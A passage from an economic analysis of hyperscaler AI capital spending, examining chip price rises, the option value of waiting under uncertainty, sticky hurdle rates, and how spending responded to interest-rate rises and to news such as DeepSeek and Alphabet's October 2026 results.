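If the other hyperscalers faced the same 15 percent average price increase, the $755 billion that the five firms were expected to spend in 2026 would buy what $656 billion bought before. The quantity they buy would rise by 72 percent, compared with 98 percent for their spending, and higher prices would account for about a quarter of the extra spending. The true share could be higher or lower, since firms buy different mixes of chips and sign contracts at different times.

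Better chips increase the computing power this equipment provides. If chips would otherwise have provided the usual 30 percent more computing power per dollar, a 15 percent price increase would reduce that gain to about 13 percent. The five firms' spending would then buy about 2.2 times as much computing power as in 2025. In this calculation, the shortage slows the fall in the cost of compute but does not reverse it.

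Dividing Microsoft's 40 percent increase in quantity by its 15 percent increase in prices suggests a supply elasticity of about 2.6 over one year. That is probably much too high for the whole industry, because Microsoft could outbid other buyers and suppliers would have increased their output somewhat even without higher prices. If half of the increase in quantity would have happened anyway, the elasticity falls to 1.3. A 10 percent subsidy would then raise the quantity of compute by about 7 percent and its price by about 5 percent.

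## Whether uncertain returns make firms wait or hurry

A manager who approves a data centre today doesn't know whether AI will add a few percent to the economy or transform it. The user-cost formula, as used so far, replaces that range with a single expected return, but the uncertainty itself can raise or lower spending. Firms have reason to own more equipment now because the gains could be enormous, but they also have reason to wait for news because they could be stuck with equipment nobody wants.

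### The chance of another jump

In Wachter and Wachter's formula for the desired stock, the term Ω represents the chance of further large gains:

Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p × e^((1−α)ξ)

Here p is the chance that AI productivity jumps again next year, and ξ (xi) sets the size of the jump. They assume it would be as large as the jump they infer from recent spending, a factor of about 2.7. Existing equipment would then earn 93 percent more, so e^((1−α)ξ) is 1.93. Ω is the average of 1 (no jump) and 1.93 (a jump), weighted by their probabilities.

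If p is 50 percent, Ω is 1.47. The formula raises Ω to the power of 1.5, so the desired stock grows by 78 percent, from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. For cheaper capital to have the same effect, the required return would have to fall from 15 to about 2 percent, which would lower the user cost from 40 to about 27 percent.

| Yearly chance of a jump (p) | Ω | Desired stock, $ billion | User cost with the same effect |
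|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1,669 | 40.0% |
| 4% | 1.04 | 1,763 | 38.6% |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1,908 | 36.6% |
| 25% | 1.23 | 2,287 | 32.4% |
| 50% | 1.47 | 2,966 | 27.3% |

Nobody can measure p, the probability of a jump. Wachter and Wachter set it at 50 percent for 2028 and 2029 because that value represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will come, and they point out that forecasts of human-level AI vary by decades. For later years they infer 4 percent from share prices. At that probability, the desired stock is only 6 percent larger than it would be with no chance of a jump.

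A 50 percent chance of a 2.7-fold jump in productivity leads firms to buy more equipment because it raises average productivity by 85 percent. The uncertainty itself slightly reduces how much they buy. If firms knew for certain that productivity would rise by 85 percent, they would want $3,080 billion of equipment, slightly more than they want when the jump is uncertain.

The calculation also assumes that firms can sell equipment without a loss. Suppose that no jump comes and the odds fall back to 4 percent in 2030. Firms would then own $2,224 billion of equipment after a year's depreciation but want only $1,763 billion. They would have to sell about $460 billion of it at full value while every other owner was also trying to sell.

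### The option value of waiting

If firms can't undo an investment, they may gain by delaying it until they know more. Bernanke's 1980 working paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, published in 1983, shows when delay is worthwhile. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea into a general theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

Suppose a firm can buy $100 million of AI equipment, with a user cost of 40 percent. The equipment would earn $45 million in the first year. At the end of that year, the firm will learn whether demand is strong or weak, with each equally likely. From then on, $100 million of equipment would earn $60 million a year if demand is strong and $30 million if it is weak.

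Dividing expected earnings by the user cost gives the value of the equipment, 45/0.4 = $112.5 million. That is more than it costs, so the purchase is profitable. But the firm does better by waiting a year:

- Buying now brings in $45 million in the first year, against a user cost of $40 million, for a gain of $5 million.
- If demand turns out weak, the firm is left with equipment that would cost $75 million to buy but is worth only $56.25 million to the firm. That is a loss of $18.75 million, with a probability of one half, or $9.4 million on average.

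The firm therefore gains $4.4 million on average by waiting. This calculation follows Bernanke's rule that a firm should invest now only if delay would cost it more than the probability of a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake.

Only the possible bad news affects the timing. The $60 million doesn't appear in this comparison because, if demand is strong, the firm can buy equipment at the end of the year whether or not it bought any earlier. Raising the figure to $100 million would make the project much more valuable but would not be a reason to start sooner.

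The margin firms should demand before investing can be large. McDonald and Siegel found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under reasonable assumptions, it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. But AI chips lose value quickly, so a firm that invests and regrets it has less capital tied up a year later. The next table repeats the example for different depreciation rates. In each row, first-year earnings are again 12.5 percent above the user cost, then rise or fall by a third.

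| Yearly loss of value | Gain from buying now, $ million | Expected loss from being stuck, $ million | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.8 | 11.6 | wait |
| 25% | 5.0 | 9.4 | wait |
| 50% | 8.1 | 6.3 | buy now |

Firms should therefore be more cautious about buildings than about chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that owners of AI data centres have to reinvest more often than owners of traditional assets. This is expensive, but it also gives them frequent chances to stop investing.

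Fast depreciation also limits how much irreversibility changes the earlier result. If firms could never sell equipment and the rest of the model stayed the same, they would want about $2,810 billion of it in the last year of 50 percent odds, instead of $2,966 billion. The reduction is only 5 percent because any surplus would depreciate away within two years. The worst outcome in this calculation is that productivity stops rising, and the reduction would be larger if much worse outcomes were possible.

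Waiting also has no value unless useful news is coming. Bernanke writes that uncertainty "which is not likely to be shortly reduced" does not affect the decision. Firms won't learn next year whether AI will transform the economy by 2040, so that question gives them little reason to pause. A pending law or the release of a new generation of chips can give them more reason, because that uncertainty may soon be resolved. Bernanke's example is an energy cartel that forms unexpectedly and may or may not last. Building machines that use a lot of energy would be a mistake if the cartel lasts, and building energy-saving machines would be a mistake if it doesn't. Investment can collapse until investors learn which will happen, even though both kinds of machine look more profitable than holding cash.

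### Queues and rivals

The example assumes that the firm can get equipment as soon as good news arrives, which may not be true in a shortage. Suppose the firm has a delivery slot today and would have to wait an extra year if it gave the slot up. If demand turned out strong, the firm would miss a year in which its remaining $75 million of equipment could have earned $15 million more than the user cost. Adjusted for the probability of strong demand and for the delay, that loss is about $6.5 million, more than the $4.4 million the firm gains by waiting. Buying now is therefore better, and its advantage grows with the size of the possible gain. Ω works the same way, because Wachter and Wachter assume that firms must choose their equipment a year before they learn whether productivity has jumped.

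A firm that waits may also pay more per unit of compute when it catches up. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the extra costs of expanding quickly more than quadruple when the pace of investment doubles. Under that assumption, a firm that skips a year and then buys twice as much would incur more than double the extra costs of a firm that spread the same purchases evenly over both years.

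A competitor can make waiting even more expensive. In the original example, with no queue, a firm that waits can expect to make $25 million (a 50 percent chance of $50 million). If buying now would secure the firm's customers, and there is more than a 17.5 percent chance that a competitor will sign them up while it waits, the firm should buy now.

*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) studies this problem for firms that anticipate each other's decisions about when to expand. A firm with no competitors invests only when it expects a large profit beyond its required return. Grenadier finds that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so firms invest when they expect to do little better than break even.

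Uncertainty still matters in a competitive industry. To calculate the break-even point correctly, firms have to allow for what their rivals will do later. If demand is strong, everyone builds and prices fall, but if demand is weak, nobody can remove existing capacity. Competition therefore limits the gains but not the losses, so firms need higher earnings at the start to compensate.

When only two firms compete and moving first is an advantage, more uncertainty can speed up investment. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, show this in a model where each firm can make one irreversible investment at any time. More uncertainty makes the second firm wait longer, which gives the first firm more time alone in the market and makes being first more valuable. The hyperscalers seem closer to this case than to a market with hundreds of small firms, but the result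 depends on an early lead being worth something. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a lead lasts. They find that a developer that stops improving its model loses value as fast as the frontier advances, which also makes pausing expensive.

### Building to find out

A developer can't learn how well a much larger model works until it or another company trains one. Suppose a training cluster is expected to lose $2 billion, but has a one-in-five chance of revealing a follow-up project worth $20 billion more than it costs. If the results are bad, the developer drops the follow-up and loses money only on the cluster. The chance to invest in the follow-up is therefore worth $4 billion on average, which exceeds the expected loss, so the cluster is worth building.

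AI developers invest in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of current frontier training runs at about $500 million and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. Each generation gives developers evidence about whether the next one is worth paying for. But competitors can learn much of this by testing the finished model, so every developer has some reason to let another go first.

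Economists call these later opportunities growth options. A CFA Institute (2014) summary of Nicholas Bloom's work gives the dot-com boom as an example of uncertainty encouraging investment in this way. It is an awkward precedent, since many of the opportunities investors paid for turned out to be worthless.

Data for the whole economy show both effects. *Good and bad uncertainty* (Segal, Shaliastovich and Yaron, 2015) distinguishes volatility caused by unexpectedly good growth from volatility caused by unexpectedly bad growth. The good kind predicts more investment, and the bad kind predicts less. *Fluctuations in Uncertainty* (Bloom, 2013) concludes that uncertainty reduces investment in the short run but may encourage innovation in the longer run. Neither result comes from AI, where uncertainty has an unusually large upside.

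### Why small policy changes may do little

Uncertainty also affects how strongly firms respond to other changes, such as shifts in demand. Nick Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen tested this in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics* (2007), using data on 672 British manufacturing companies from 1972 to 1991. They measured each company's uncertainty by the daily movement of its share price, and changes in demand by its sales growth. In the first year, investment at a company at the upper quartile of uncertainty typically responded half as strongly to demand as investment at a company at the lower quartile.

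The reason is that an uncertain firm neither buys nor sells equipment until conditions have changed a lot. After a small improvement, most projects are still not worth starting, but a large improvement makes many of them worthwhile. Consistent with this, the three economists found that large changes in demand had disproportionately large effects.

If AI firms behaved the same way, a tax break that raised equipment purchases by 10 percent in a calm year would raise them by only about 5 percent in a very uncertain one. Uncertainty probably weakens the effect on AI firms by less than this. Factory machinery lasts much longer than AI chips, so manufacturers had more to lose from a mistake. The hyperscalers also buy equipment continually, so they always have some projects close to approval, while a manufacturer that has stopped buying may have none.

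News that changes the odds of a very large payoff could have a much larger effect. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, a 2.7 percent yearly chance of another jump, up from zero, offsets a one-percentage-point rise in the required return. An impressive new model could easily change managers' estimates of that chance by more than 2.7 percentage points. A law capping what AI companies are allowed to build or earn could do the same, since it would remove the outcomes that justify much of the equipment. A delay in passing such a law might itself reduce investment, because firms would have good reason to wait for the result.

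### Do AI firms keep a way out?

The rapid growth of capex in 2026 gives little sign that firms are waiting. When customers are queueing for compute, firms that delay lose revenue. Getting power sooner therefore matters more than getting it cheaply, as the title of *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) suggests. The paper values lost time at the market rent for an H100 chip, $2.40 an hour. At that rent, a data centre with 100,000 H100s loses $2.1 billion of revenue, before running costs, for each year that it stands idle.

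Firms can still limit what they commit at each stage. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. A company that starts with the building and power can therefore put off committing about two thirds of the cost until the site is nearly ready. It takes the greater risk on the building and power infrastructure, which last longest but also take the longest to build.

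Leases can also let firms leave a building. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that Meta's four-year leases on its Hyperion data centre give the company some flexibility while the technology is changing. But Meta can't leave until 2033, and the sale price it has guaranteed could make leaving expensive.

AI developers have some cancellation rights too. Anthropic can cancel about $190 billion of its compute contracts, but the rest is a firm commitment worth several times its current annual spending. Microsoft has signed leases that begin at various dates up to its 2031 fiscal year. Both companies appear to worry more about running short of capacity than about having too much.

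Other contracts move the risk to customers. Some of Oracle's customers supply their own chips, so they bear the loss if those chips become obsolete. Amazon's expected spending in 2027 depends partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use a combined seven gigawatts of its Trainium chips, according to Wachter and Wachter. These contracts make building safer for Oracle and Amazon but don't change the total risk.

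A firm with too much equipment can also rent it out. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* treats the market rent as the minimum an hour of computing should be worth to its owner, because an owner with no better use for it could rent it out. Renting protects a single company whose models fail, as when xAI rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. It offers much less protection if demand for AI falls everywhere, because the rent would fall too.

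In that case, the owners of rented buildings could suffer first. Van Nieuwerburgh expects hyperscalers to move work from leased data centres to ones they own. They could do so only as leases expired, so the response to bad news would be small in the first year and grow over several years. Orders for new chips could fall much sooner, except where firms had already promised to buy them.

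## What happened to spending when interest rates rose

Most finance chiefs say that a modest change in interest rates would not alter their company's investment. *The Insensitivity of Investment to Interest Rates* (Sharpe and Suarez, 2014) uses answers to two questions from a September 2012 survey of US companies by Duke University and *CFO Magazine*. Finance chiefs said how far their borrowing costs would have to fall before they invested more, and how far those costs would have to rise before they delayed or stopped projects, assuming that demand and other costs stayed the same. About 540 answered each question.

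| Change in borrowing costs needed | Would invest more after a fall | Would invest less after a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point or less | 8% | 16% |
| 2 points | 8% | 16% |
| 3 points or more | 16% | 31% |
| No change would matter | 68% | 37% |

About half of the companies that would ignore any rise in interest rates said they had enough cash or didn't depend on new debt. Companies that planned to borrow were 28 percentage points more likely to cut investment after some rise in rates. Companies that expected revenue to grow 10 percentage points faster were 11 percentage points less likely to cut.

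These two results have opposite implications for the hyperscalers. Their cloud businesses are growing very fast, but most now have to borrow, which they hardly did in 2022.

These answers held up fairly well, even though the question was hypothetical. Long-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point over the following year, and most companies again reported little effect when surveyed about their reaction. A bigger problem than the hypothetical question is that the answers don't give an elasticity, because a company that would postpone one small project counts as much as one that would stop investing altogether. More than half of the companies also had revenues below $100 million, although Sharpe and Suarez found no link between a company's size and its sensitivity to interest rates.

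### Hurdle rates that barely move

A company can ignore interest rates if its hurdle rate, the minimum return it demands from a project, is far above them. In 2012 the average hurdle rate was 14.1 percent, while companies with a middling credit rating paid about 4 percent on their bonds. Sharpe and Suarez also compared surveys going back to 1985 and found that the average hurdle rate fell by only about two percentage points while market interest rates fell by about eight. The most common answer was 15 percent throughout, which suggests that many companies used a rule of thumb rather than calculating the rate.

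Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, followed individual companies over time. With a team of assistants, they read 74,000 paragraphs from conference calls between 2002 and 2021 and recorded every hurdle rate managers mentioned and the managers' own estimates of their cost of capital. The data cover about 2,500 large companies in 20 countries.

When a company's estimated cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its hurdle rate did not change, on average, within two years. The next table uses these results in Wachter and Wachter's formula for AI equipment, starting from a required return of 15 percent.

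| Time since the cost of capital rose by one point | Rise in hurdle rate | Change in desired AI equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 years | 0.25 points | −0.9% |
| 7–11 years | 0.7 points | −2.6% |
| Standard theory, at once | 1 point | −3.6% |

An AI chip with a four-year useful life would be due for replacement before the hurdle rate had risen by half a percentage point.

Companies often leave their hurdle rates unchanged even when they know their cost of capital has changed. Gormsen and Huber's 2025 research summary, *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, reports that about 65 percent of companies revise their estimated cost of capital within one or two years, but only about 15 percent change their hurdle rate. Many managers told analysts that a stable hurdle rate keeps the company from expanding for its own sake. Companies with little competition could leave the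 rate unchanged for longest.

When the gap between a company's hurdle rate (the return its managers demand) and its cost of capital widened by one percentage point, its investment over the next year fell by 0.9 percent of its capital. So managers seem to adjust investment when their hurdle rate changes, but they rarely adjust that rate to the market.

If a company leaves its hurdle rate unchanged while expected inflation rises by one point, the return it demands after inflation falls by one point. In the formula for AI equipment, a fall in that return from 15 to 14 percent raises the desired stock by 3.9 percent. Gormsen and Huber find that companies with the stickiest hurdle rates invest more when expected inflation rises. Investment may therefore go up for a while when a central bank raises interest rates because of inflation.

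There are two reasons to expect AI companies to react faster than these averages. First, the cost of capital mostly fell between 2002 and 2021, and the 2012 survey suggests that companies respond more to rises than to falls. Second, lenders can turn down a company like Oracle or CoreWeave, or charge it more, regardless of the company's hurdle rate.

### The rate rises of 2022 and 2023

The Fed raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to 5.25–5.5 percent in July 2023. US housing investment reacted quickly, falling at an annual rate of 26.5 percent in the second half of 2022, while business investment as a whole rose at a rate of 4.7 percent, according to the Richmond Fed's *Whither Capital Spending?* (2023).

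Higher interest rates affected more companies as time passed. *How Are Interest Rates Impacting Spending?* (Edwards and Weitz, 2023) reports that about 40 percent of finance chiefs had cut spending because of interest rates by the third quarter of 2023, up from about 30 percent in late 2022. A third expected no effect, close to the 37 percent who had said in 2012 that no rise would matter. The cuts were probably small, since 68 percent of the affected companies still planned to invest in the next six months, compared with 72 percent of the unaffected ones. John Graham, who directs the survey, told MNI in *Higher Rates Finally Begin To Bite US Firms* that it had taken an increase of as much as five percentage points to start affecting companies.

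Torsten Slok of Apollo argues that data centres escaped even this mild effect. He notes that US spending on building offices fell after the Fed began raising rates, while spending on building data centres kept climbing. He has given three explanations for the difference. In Apollo's *AI Boom* he credits the rising share prices of the big technology companies, which he says ultimately finance the data centres. In Apollo's *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers* he says that investors expected AI to earn more than the higher cost of capital. By May 2026 he was pointing to fear of missing out. The construction figures fit all three explanations, so we can't tell from them which is right.

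Slok's figures don't isolate the effect of interest rates. Offices lost tenants after the pandemic because many people kept working from home, so developers would have built fewer of them even if rates had stayed at zero. Demand for data centres was growing at the same time. The figures do show that higher rates did not stop data-centre construction, though it might have grown faster without them. The figures also leave out chips and servers, which make up most of the cost of a data centre.

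The hyperscalers' capex, which includes the chips, looks more affected by higher interest rates. The five largest spenders' capex was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, and it surged only in 2024. From the first two years alone, one could conclude that higher rates had stopped the growth.

Only two of the five firms cut their spending, so that conclusion would also be premature. Amazon spent $11 billion less and Meta $3 billion less, while Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet together spent $9 billion more.

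Amazon's spending cut had little to do with computing. The company had roughly doubled its delivery network during the pandemic, and it told investors that lower spending on warehouses and transport explained most of the fall. Excluding Amazon, total spending rose by 7 percent.

Meta's case is less clear. In early 2023 it said it would spend less on construction because it was switching to a data-centre design that suited AI better. It was also cutting costs after its first fall in annual revenue. Higher interest rates may have contributed to the weak advertising market behind that fall, so they could have reduced Meta's spending even if nobody at the company considered bond yields. The cut was slightly larger than $3 billion, because Wachter and Wachter's 2022 figure leaves out lease repayments that the 2023 figure includes.

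Spending at the four firms other than Amazon most likely grew so slowly because the AI boom had barely begun. Amazon's warehouses don't explain the slow growth at these firms, whose spending rose by 47 percent the year after. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and firms needed time to order chips and plan buildings. Microsoft's and Oracle's figures for 2023 also cover fiscal years that ended in June and May, so they include only the first months of the boom.

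Flat spending in 2023 is compatible with almost any response to interest rates. Suppose the required return on AI equipment rose by three percentage points, roughly as much as long-term interest rates did after inflation. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, the firms would then want about 10 percent less equipment. If they closed a third of that gap in the first year, they would spend about $134 billion. They spent $150 billion, but a 9 percent rise in expected productivity would explain the difference. If the required return didn't change, the formula gives $155 billion, only $5 billion more than the firms spent.

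The five firms' spending rose by 51 percent in 2024, even though the Fed kept its rate at the peak until September. Better prospects for AI evidently outweighed whatever effect the higher rates had, so the surge is better evidence about expected returns than about interest rates.

### Rising rates in 2026

In September 2026 the Fed raised its interest rate for the first time since 2023. Market rates had already been rising for months, but AI companies borrowed more than ever. Technology companies had raised about $500 billion of debt since January, and Goldman Sachs expected $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*. The hyperscalers still raised their 2026 capex plans during the year, and Amazon and Alphabet expected to spend more in 2027.

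Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed*, argues that AI companies' continued borrowing weakens the Fed's main tool against inflation. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, calls AI-related demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* that Donovan thinks the Fed could offset that demand only by creating near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that do respond to it. Those parts include households with mortgages and car loans, and small businesses that borrow to pay their staff.

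Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as Fed chair, disagrees. On 28 October, after the Fed left its rate at 3.75–4 percent, he rejected the argument that investors expect returns from AI so high that borrowing costs don't matter to them. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he said (Estrada, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors*). As evidence, he pointed to the widening of credit spreads, which are the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay compared with the government.

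Wider spreads make some AI projects more expensive to finance, but they are weak evidence that the Fed caused the higher cost. Lenders may be charging more because AI companies have issued so much debt, or because they doubt that the projects will pay off. Warsh also has an interest in people believing that the Fed's main tool works.

Warsh's claim is compatible with everything Hoffman and Donovan describe, because he is talking about whether rates affect the boom at all, and they are mostly talking about whether higher rates have visibly slowed it. Powell's remark a year earlier that data-centre spending isn't especially sensitive to interest rates doesn't contradict Warsh either, because it was about small changes.

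The effect of a single rate increase is too small to distinguish between them. By the earlier estimate, an increase of one percentage point reduces the amount of equipment the five hyperscalers want by $79 billion, so a quarter-point increase reduces it by about $20 billion. If they make a third of that adjustment in the first year, they spend about $7 billion less in 2027, or 0.6 percent of the expected total. Nobody can forecast their spending that precisely. In July, the low and high ends of four firms' plans for 2026 were $25 billion apart.

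The Fed may make larger increases. "Almost all" officials at the October meeting thought further increases would probably be appropriate, according to minutes released on 18 November. Many observed that demand from the AI buildout was still straining supply and raising the prices of consumer technology. Two officials raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026). Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, leaned towards a quarter point but said the Fed should consider half a point if inflation was high. As of 5 December, the Fed's next meeting was due on 8 and 9 December. In mid-November, traders put the chance of a quarter-point increase at about 96 percent.

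### Why spending and interest rates can rise together

AI investment probably raises interest rates, which makes it hard to tell how it responds to them. In September 2026 Warsh said that the hyperscalers' borrowing was helping to raise yields on US government bonds. "The competition for capital is real," he said (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). When AI companies offer investors hundreds of billions of dollars of new bonds, other borrowers have to pay higher interest to attract the same investors.

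The boom also affects the Fed's decisions. If data centres push up the prices of memory and electrical equipment, the Fed has more reason to raise rates. Higher share prices also increase demand. The US stock market rose by 80 percent between the release of ChatGPT and July 2026, and people spend about three cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, according to Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed. He estimates that this adds between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP to consumption each year.

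AI investment's effect on interest rates may still be modest. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of US GDP since 2018, because housing investment has shrunk as AI investment has grown. If housing investment recovered, the two would compete for the same savings and push rates up further. In February 2026, Fed governor Lisa Cook suggested in her *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that AI investment may have raised the neutral rate, the interest rate at which the economy has full employment without rising inflation. If so, a rate of 4 percent would hold back spending less than it did before the pandemic.

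News about AI doesn't always push interest rates up. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields fell, on average, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. But they looked at the weeks after each release, before the hyperscalers began borrowing heavily.

An example shows how this can hide a real response. Suppose again that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates makes the hyperscalers spend $79 billion less, this time within a year. Suppose also that each extra $100 billion they spend raises market interest rates by 0.1 percentage points. The table shows what happens if better prospects make them want to spend $300 billion more, if the Fed raises rates by half a point, or if both happen in the same year.

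| | Change in interest rates, percentage points | Change in AI investment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Better prospects for AI | +0.28 | +278 |
| The Fed pushes rates up | +0.46 | −37 |
| Both | +0.74 | +241 |

In the last row, rates and investment rise together, but the firms would have spent $59 billion more if rates had not changed. An economist who knew nothing about the firms' prospects might wrongly conclude that higher rates don't reduce investment, or even that they encourage it.

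Sharpe and Suarez note that economists usually blame this problem when past data don't show that higher interest rates reduce investment. Their survey avoids the problem by telling finance chiefs to assume that demand doesn't change. They also offer a simpler explanation, that companies' required returns have little connection to recent interest rates. The work on hurdle rates supports this explanation, so the weak response in the data may be partly real.

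### Tests that could separate the two

Economists can avoid the problem by looking only at rate changes that nobody expected. Prices in financial markets reflect what traders expect the Fed to do, so a jump in those prices in the half hour around an announcement measures the surprise. The AI investment boom is very unlikely to have caused the jump, because traders already knew about it. Economists can then check whether companies invest less in the quarters after a surprise increase. However, companies may take an unexpected increase as a sign that the Fed sees a stronger economy than they do, which could encourage them to invest.

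Studies of ordinary US companies have used this method, but their results conflict when applied to AI. Pablo Ottonello and Thomas Winberry found in 2020 that companies with a low risk of default changed their investment the most when interest rates changed. That suggests Microsoft, which has the highest possible credit rating, should react more than CoreWeave. James Cloyne and three colleagues found in 2023 that young companies that pay no dividends reacted the most, and that older dividend-payers hardly reacted. That suggests CoreWeave, which is young and pays no dividends, should react more than Microsoft, which is older and pays them.

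There seems to be no study of this kind for AI compute investment, and one based on the hyperscalers' capex would probably fail. The Fed normally makes only eight scheduled announcements a year, and most surprises are a few hundredths of a percentage point. By the earlier estimate, a surprise of 0.05 points would make the five firms want about $4 billion less equipment in total, but late deliveries alone changed Microsoft's forecast for 2026 by $5 billion.

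Studying individual data-centre projects would give researchers many more cases. Some developers have loans that happen to fall due just after an unexpected rate increase, while otherwise similar developers don't have to refinance for another year. If the first group then started fewer buildings, higher rates would be the likely cause. This comparison would measure how individual developers respond. The effect on the industry could be much smaller, because a hyperscaler that still wanted the space could lease it from someone else.

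## What happened to spending when expected returns fell

If expected returns decide how much hyperscalers spend, bad news about returns should make them lower their plans. Wachter and Wachter's formula suggests that if managers came to expect 10 percent less productivity from AI, the five largest firms would want about $220 billion less equipment at the end of 2027. Closing a third of that gap during the year would cut their 2027 purchases by about $73 billion, or 7 percent. A cut that large should be visible, because the low and high ends of four firms' combined guidance for 2026 are only $20 billion apart.

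Managers' expectations matter most, because managers set the budgets. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and only roughly. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that a high share price can reflect large expected profits, a low discount rate or the hope of reselling the shares for more. So the price can fall because investors require a higher return, even if their profit forecasts haven't changed.

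Shares can also fall because managers plan to spend more. *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (财联社, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell for this reason in July 2026, even though the company had just beaten analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings. Investors apparently doubted the return on spending that managers thought worthwhile. Spending guidance is better evidence of what managers expect, although it also changes with prices and delivery dates.

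| Episode | Share prices | Plans before | Plans after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Nvidia −17% in a day | Meta: $60–65 billion for 2025 | $64–72 billion |
| Microsoft's leases, February 2025 | Microsoft −1% in a day | $80 billion for the year to June 2025 | unchanged |
| Alphabet's results, October 2026 | Alphabet −13% in a day | $195–205 billion for 2026 | unchanged, with more in 2027 |
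| Sell-off, November–December 2026 | Nasdaq −5.5% on 5 November | Four firms: $720–740 billion for 2026 | next guidance due in early 2027 |

### DeepSeek and Microsoft's leases

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost only $5.6 million. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, the hyperscalers would buy fewer.

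The hyperscalers planned to buy more compute. In early February 2025, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion that year, when analysts had expected about $58 billion, and Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion. Alphabet ended up spending $91 billion and Amazon $132 billion. Meta raised its spending guidance in April, partly because hardware had become more expensive.

DeepSeek's model may not have lowered the return on chips. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, a discovery that doubles the work each chip can do raises the desired stock of equipment by 41 percent, because each chip earns more. Satya Nadella of Microsoft made a similar argument at the time, citing the Jevons paradox, which is named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

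But the formula assumes that chip owners keep the benefit. If competition from cheap models also lowered the price of AI services by more than about 21 percent, the same discovery would make firms want less equipment. Investors may have feared lower prices while managers expected more use, so the episode is weak evidence of how managers would respond to news they considered bad.

Microsoft's behaviour a few weeks later looked more like a retreat. On 21 February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US data-centre leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. In March they added that it had dropped about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. Some of these were preliminary agreements that Microsoft didn't turn into leases. Such agreements are the cheapest thing for a firm to cut, and they never appear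 in capex.

TD Cowen thought the main reason was that Microsoft had decided not to support additional training by OpenAI. In January Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI was turning to Oracle and others. The analysts also reported that Google had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up abroad, and Meta some of it in the United States. The industry's demand had therefore not fallen by nearly as much as Microsoft's.

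Microsoft's caution was also short-lived. In April 2025 it expected its capex to grow more slowly in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. By October it expected faster growth, because it was still short of capacity.

### Alphabet's results in October 2026

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, and its shares fell by almost 13 percent the next day. Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that shares in four out of five S&P 500 companies rose that day, so investors were reacting to news about Alphabet rather than the economy.

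Most of the bad news was about search. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Search revenue grew by 12 percent to $63.4 billion, while analysts had expected 15 percent. That is a shortfall of about $1.7 billion. Alphabet's total revenue was only $0.4 billion below forecast (MarketWatch, *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years*, 2026), so its other businesses together must have brought in roughly $1.3 billion more than analysts expected. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103 percent (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026).

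Investors feared that AI was taking business away from search. If they are right, Alphabet will earn less overall but may have more reason to invest in AI. In the contest model, firms spend more when losing would also cost them their existing profits.

Alphabet kept its spending guidance for 2026. It had spent $132 billion in the first nine months, so the guidance implied $63–73 billion in the last quarter, 23 to 42 percent more than in the quarter that had just upset investors. However, only two months of the year were left, so Alphabet could have changed little.

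Alphabet's plan for 2027 is a better test. The company said it still expected capex to "increase significantly", but a firm that had cut its planned increase from 50 to 30 percent could describe both plans that way. We can conclude that Alphabet did not abandon its expansion, but not that its plans stayed the same.

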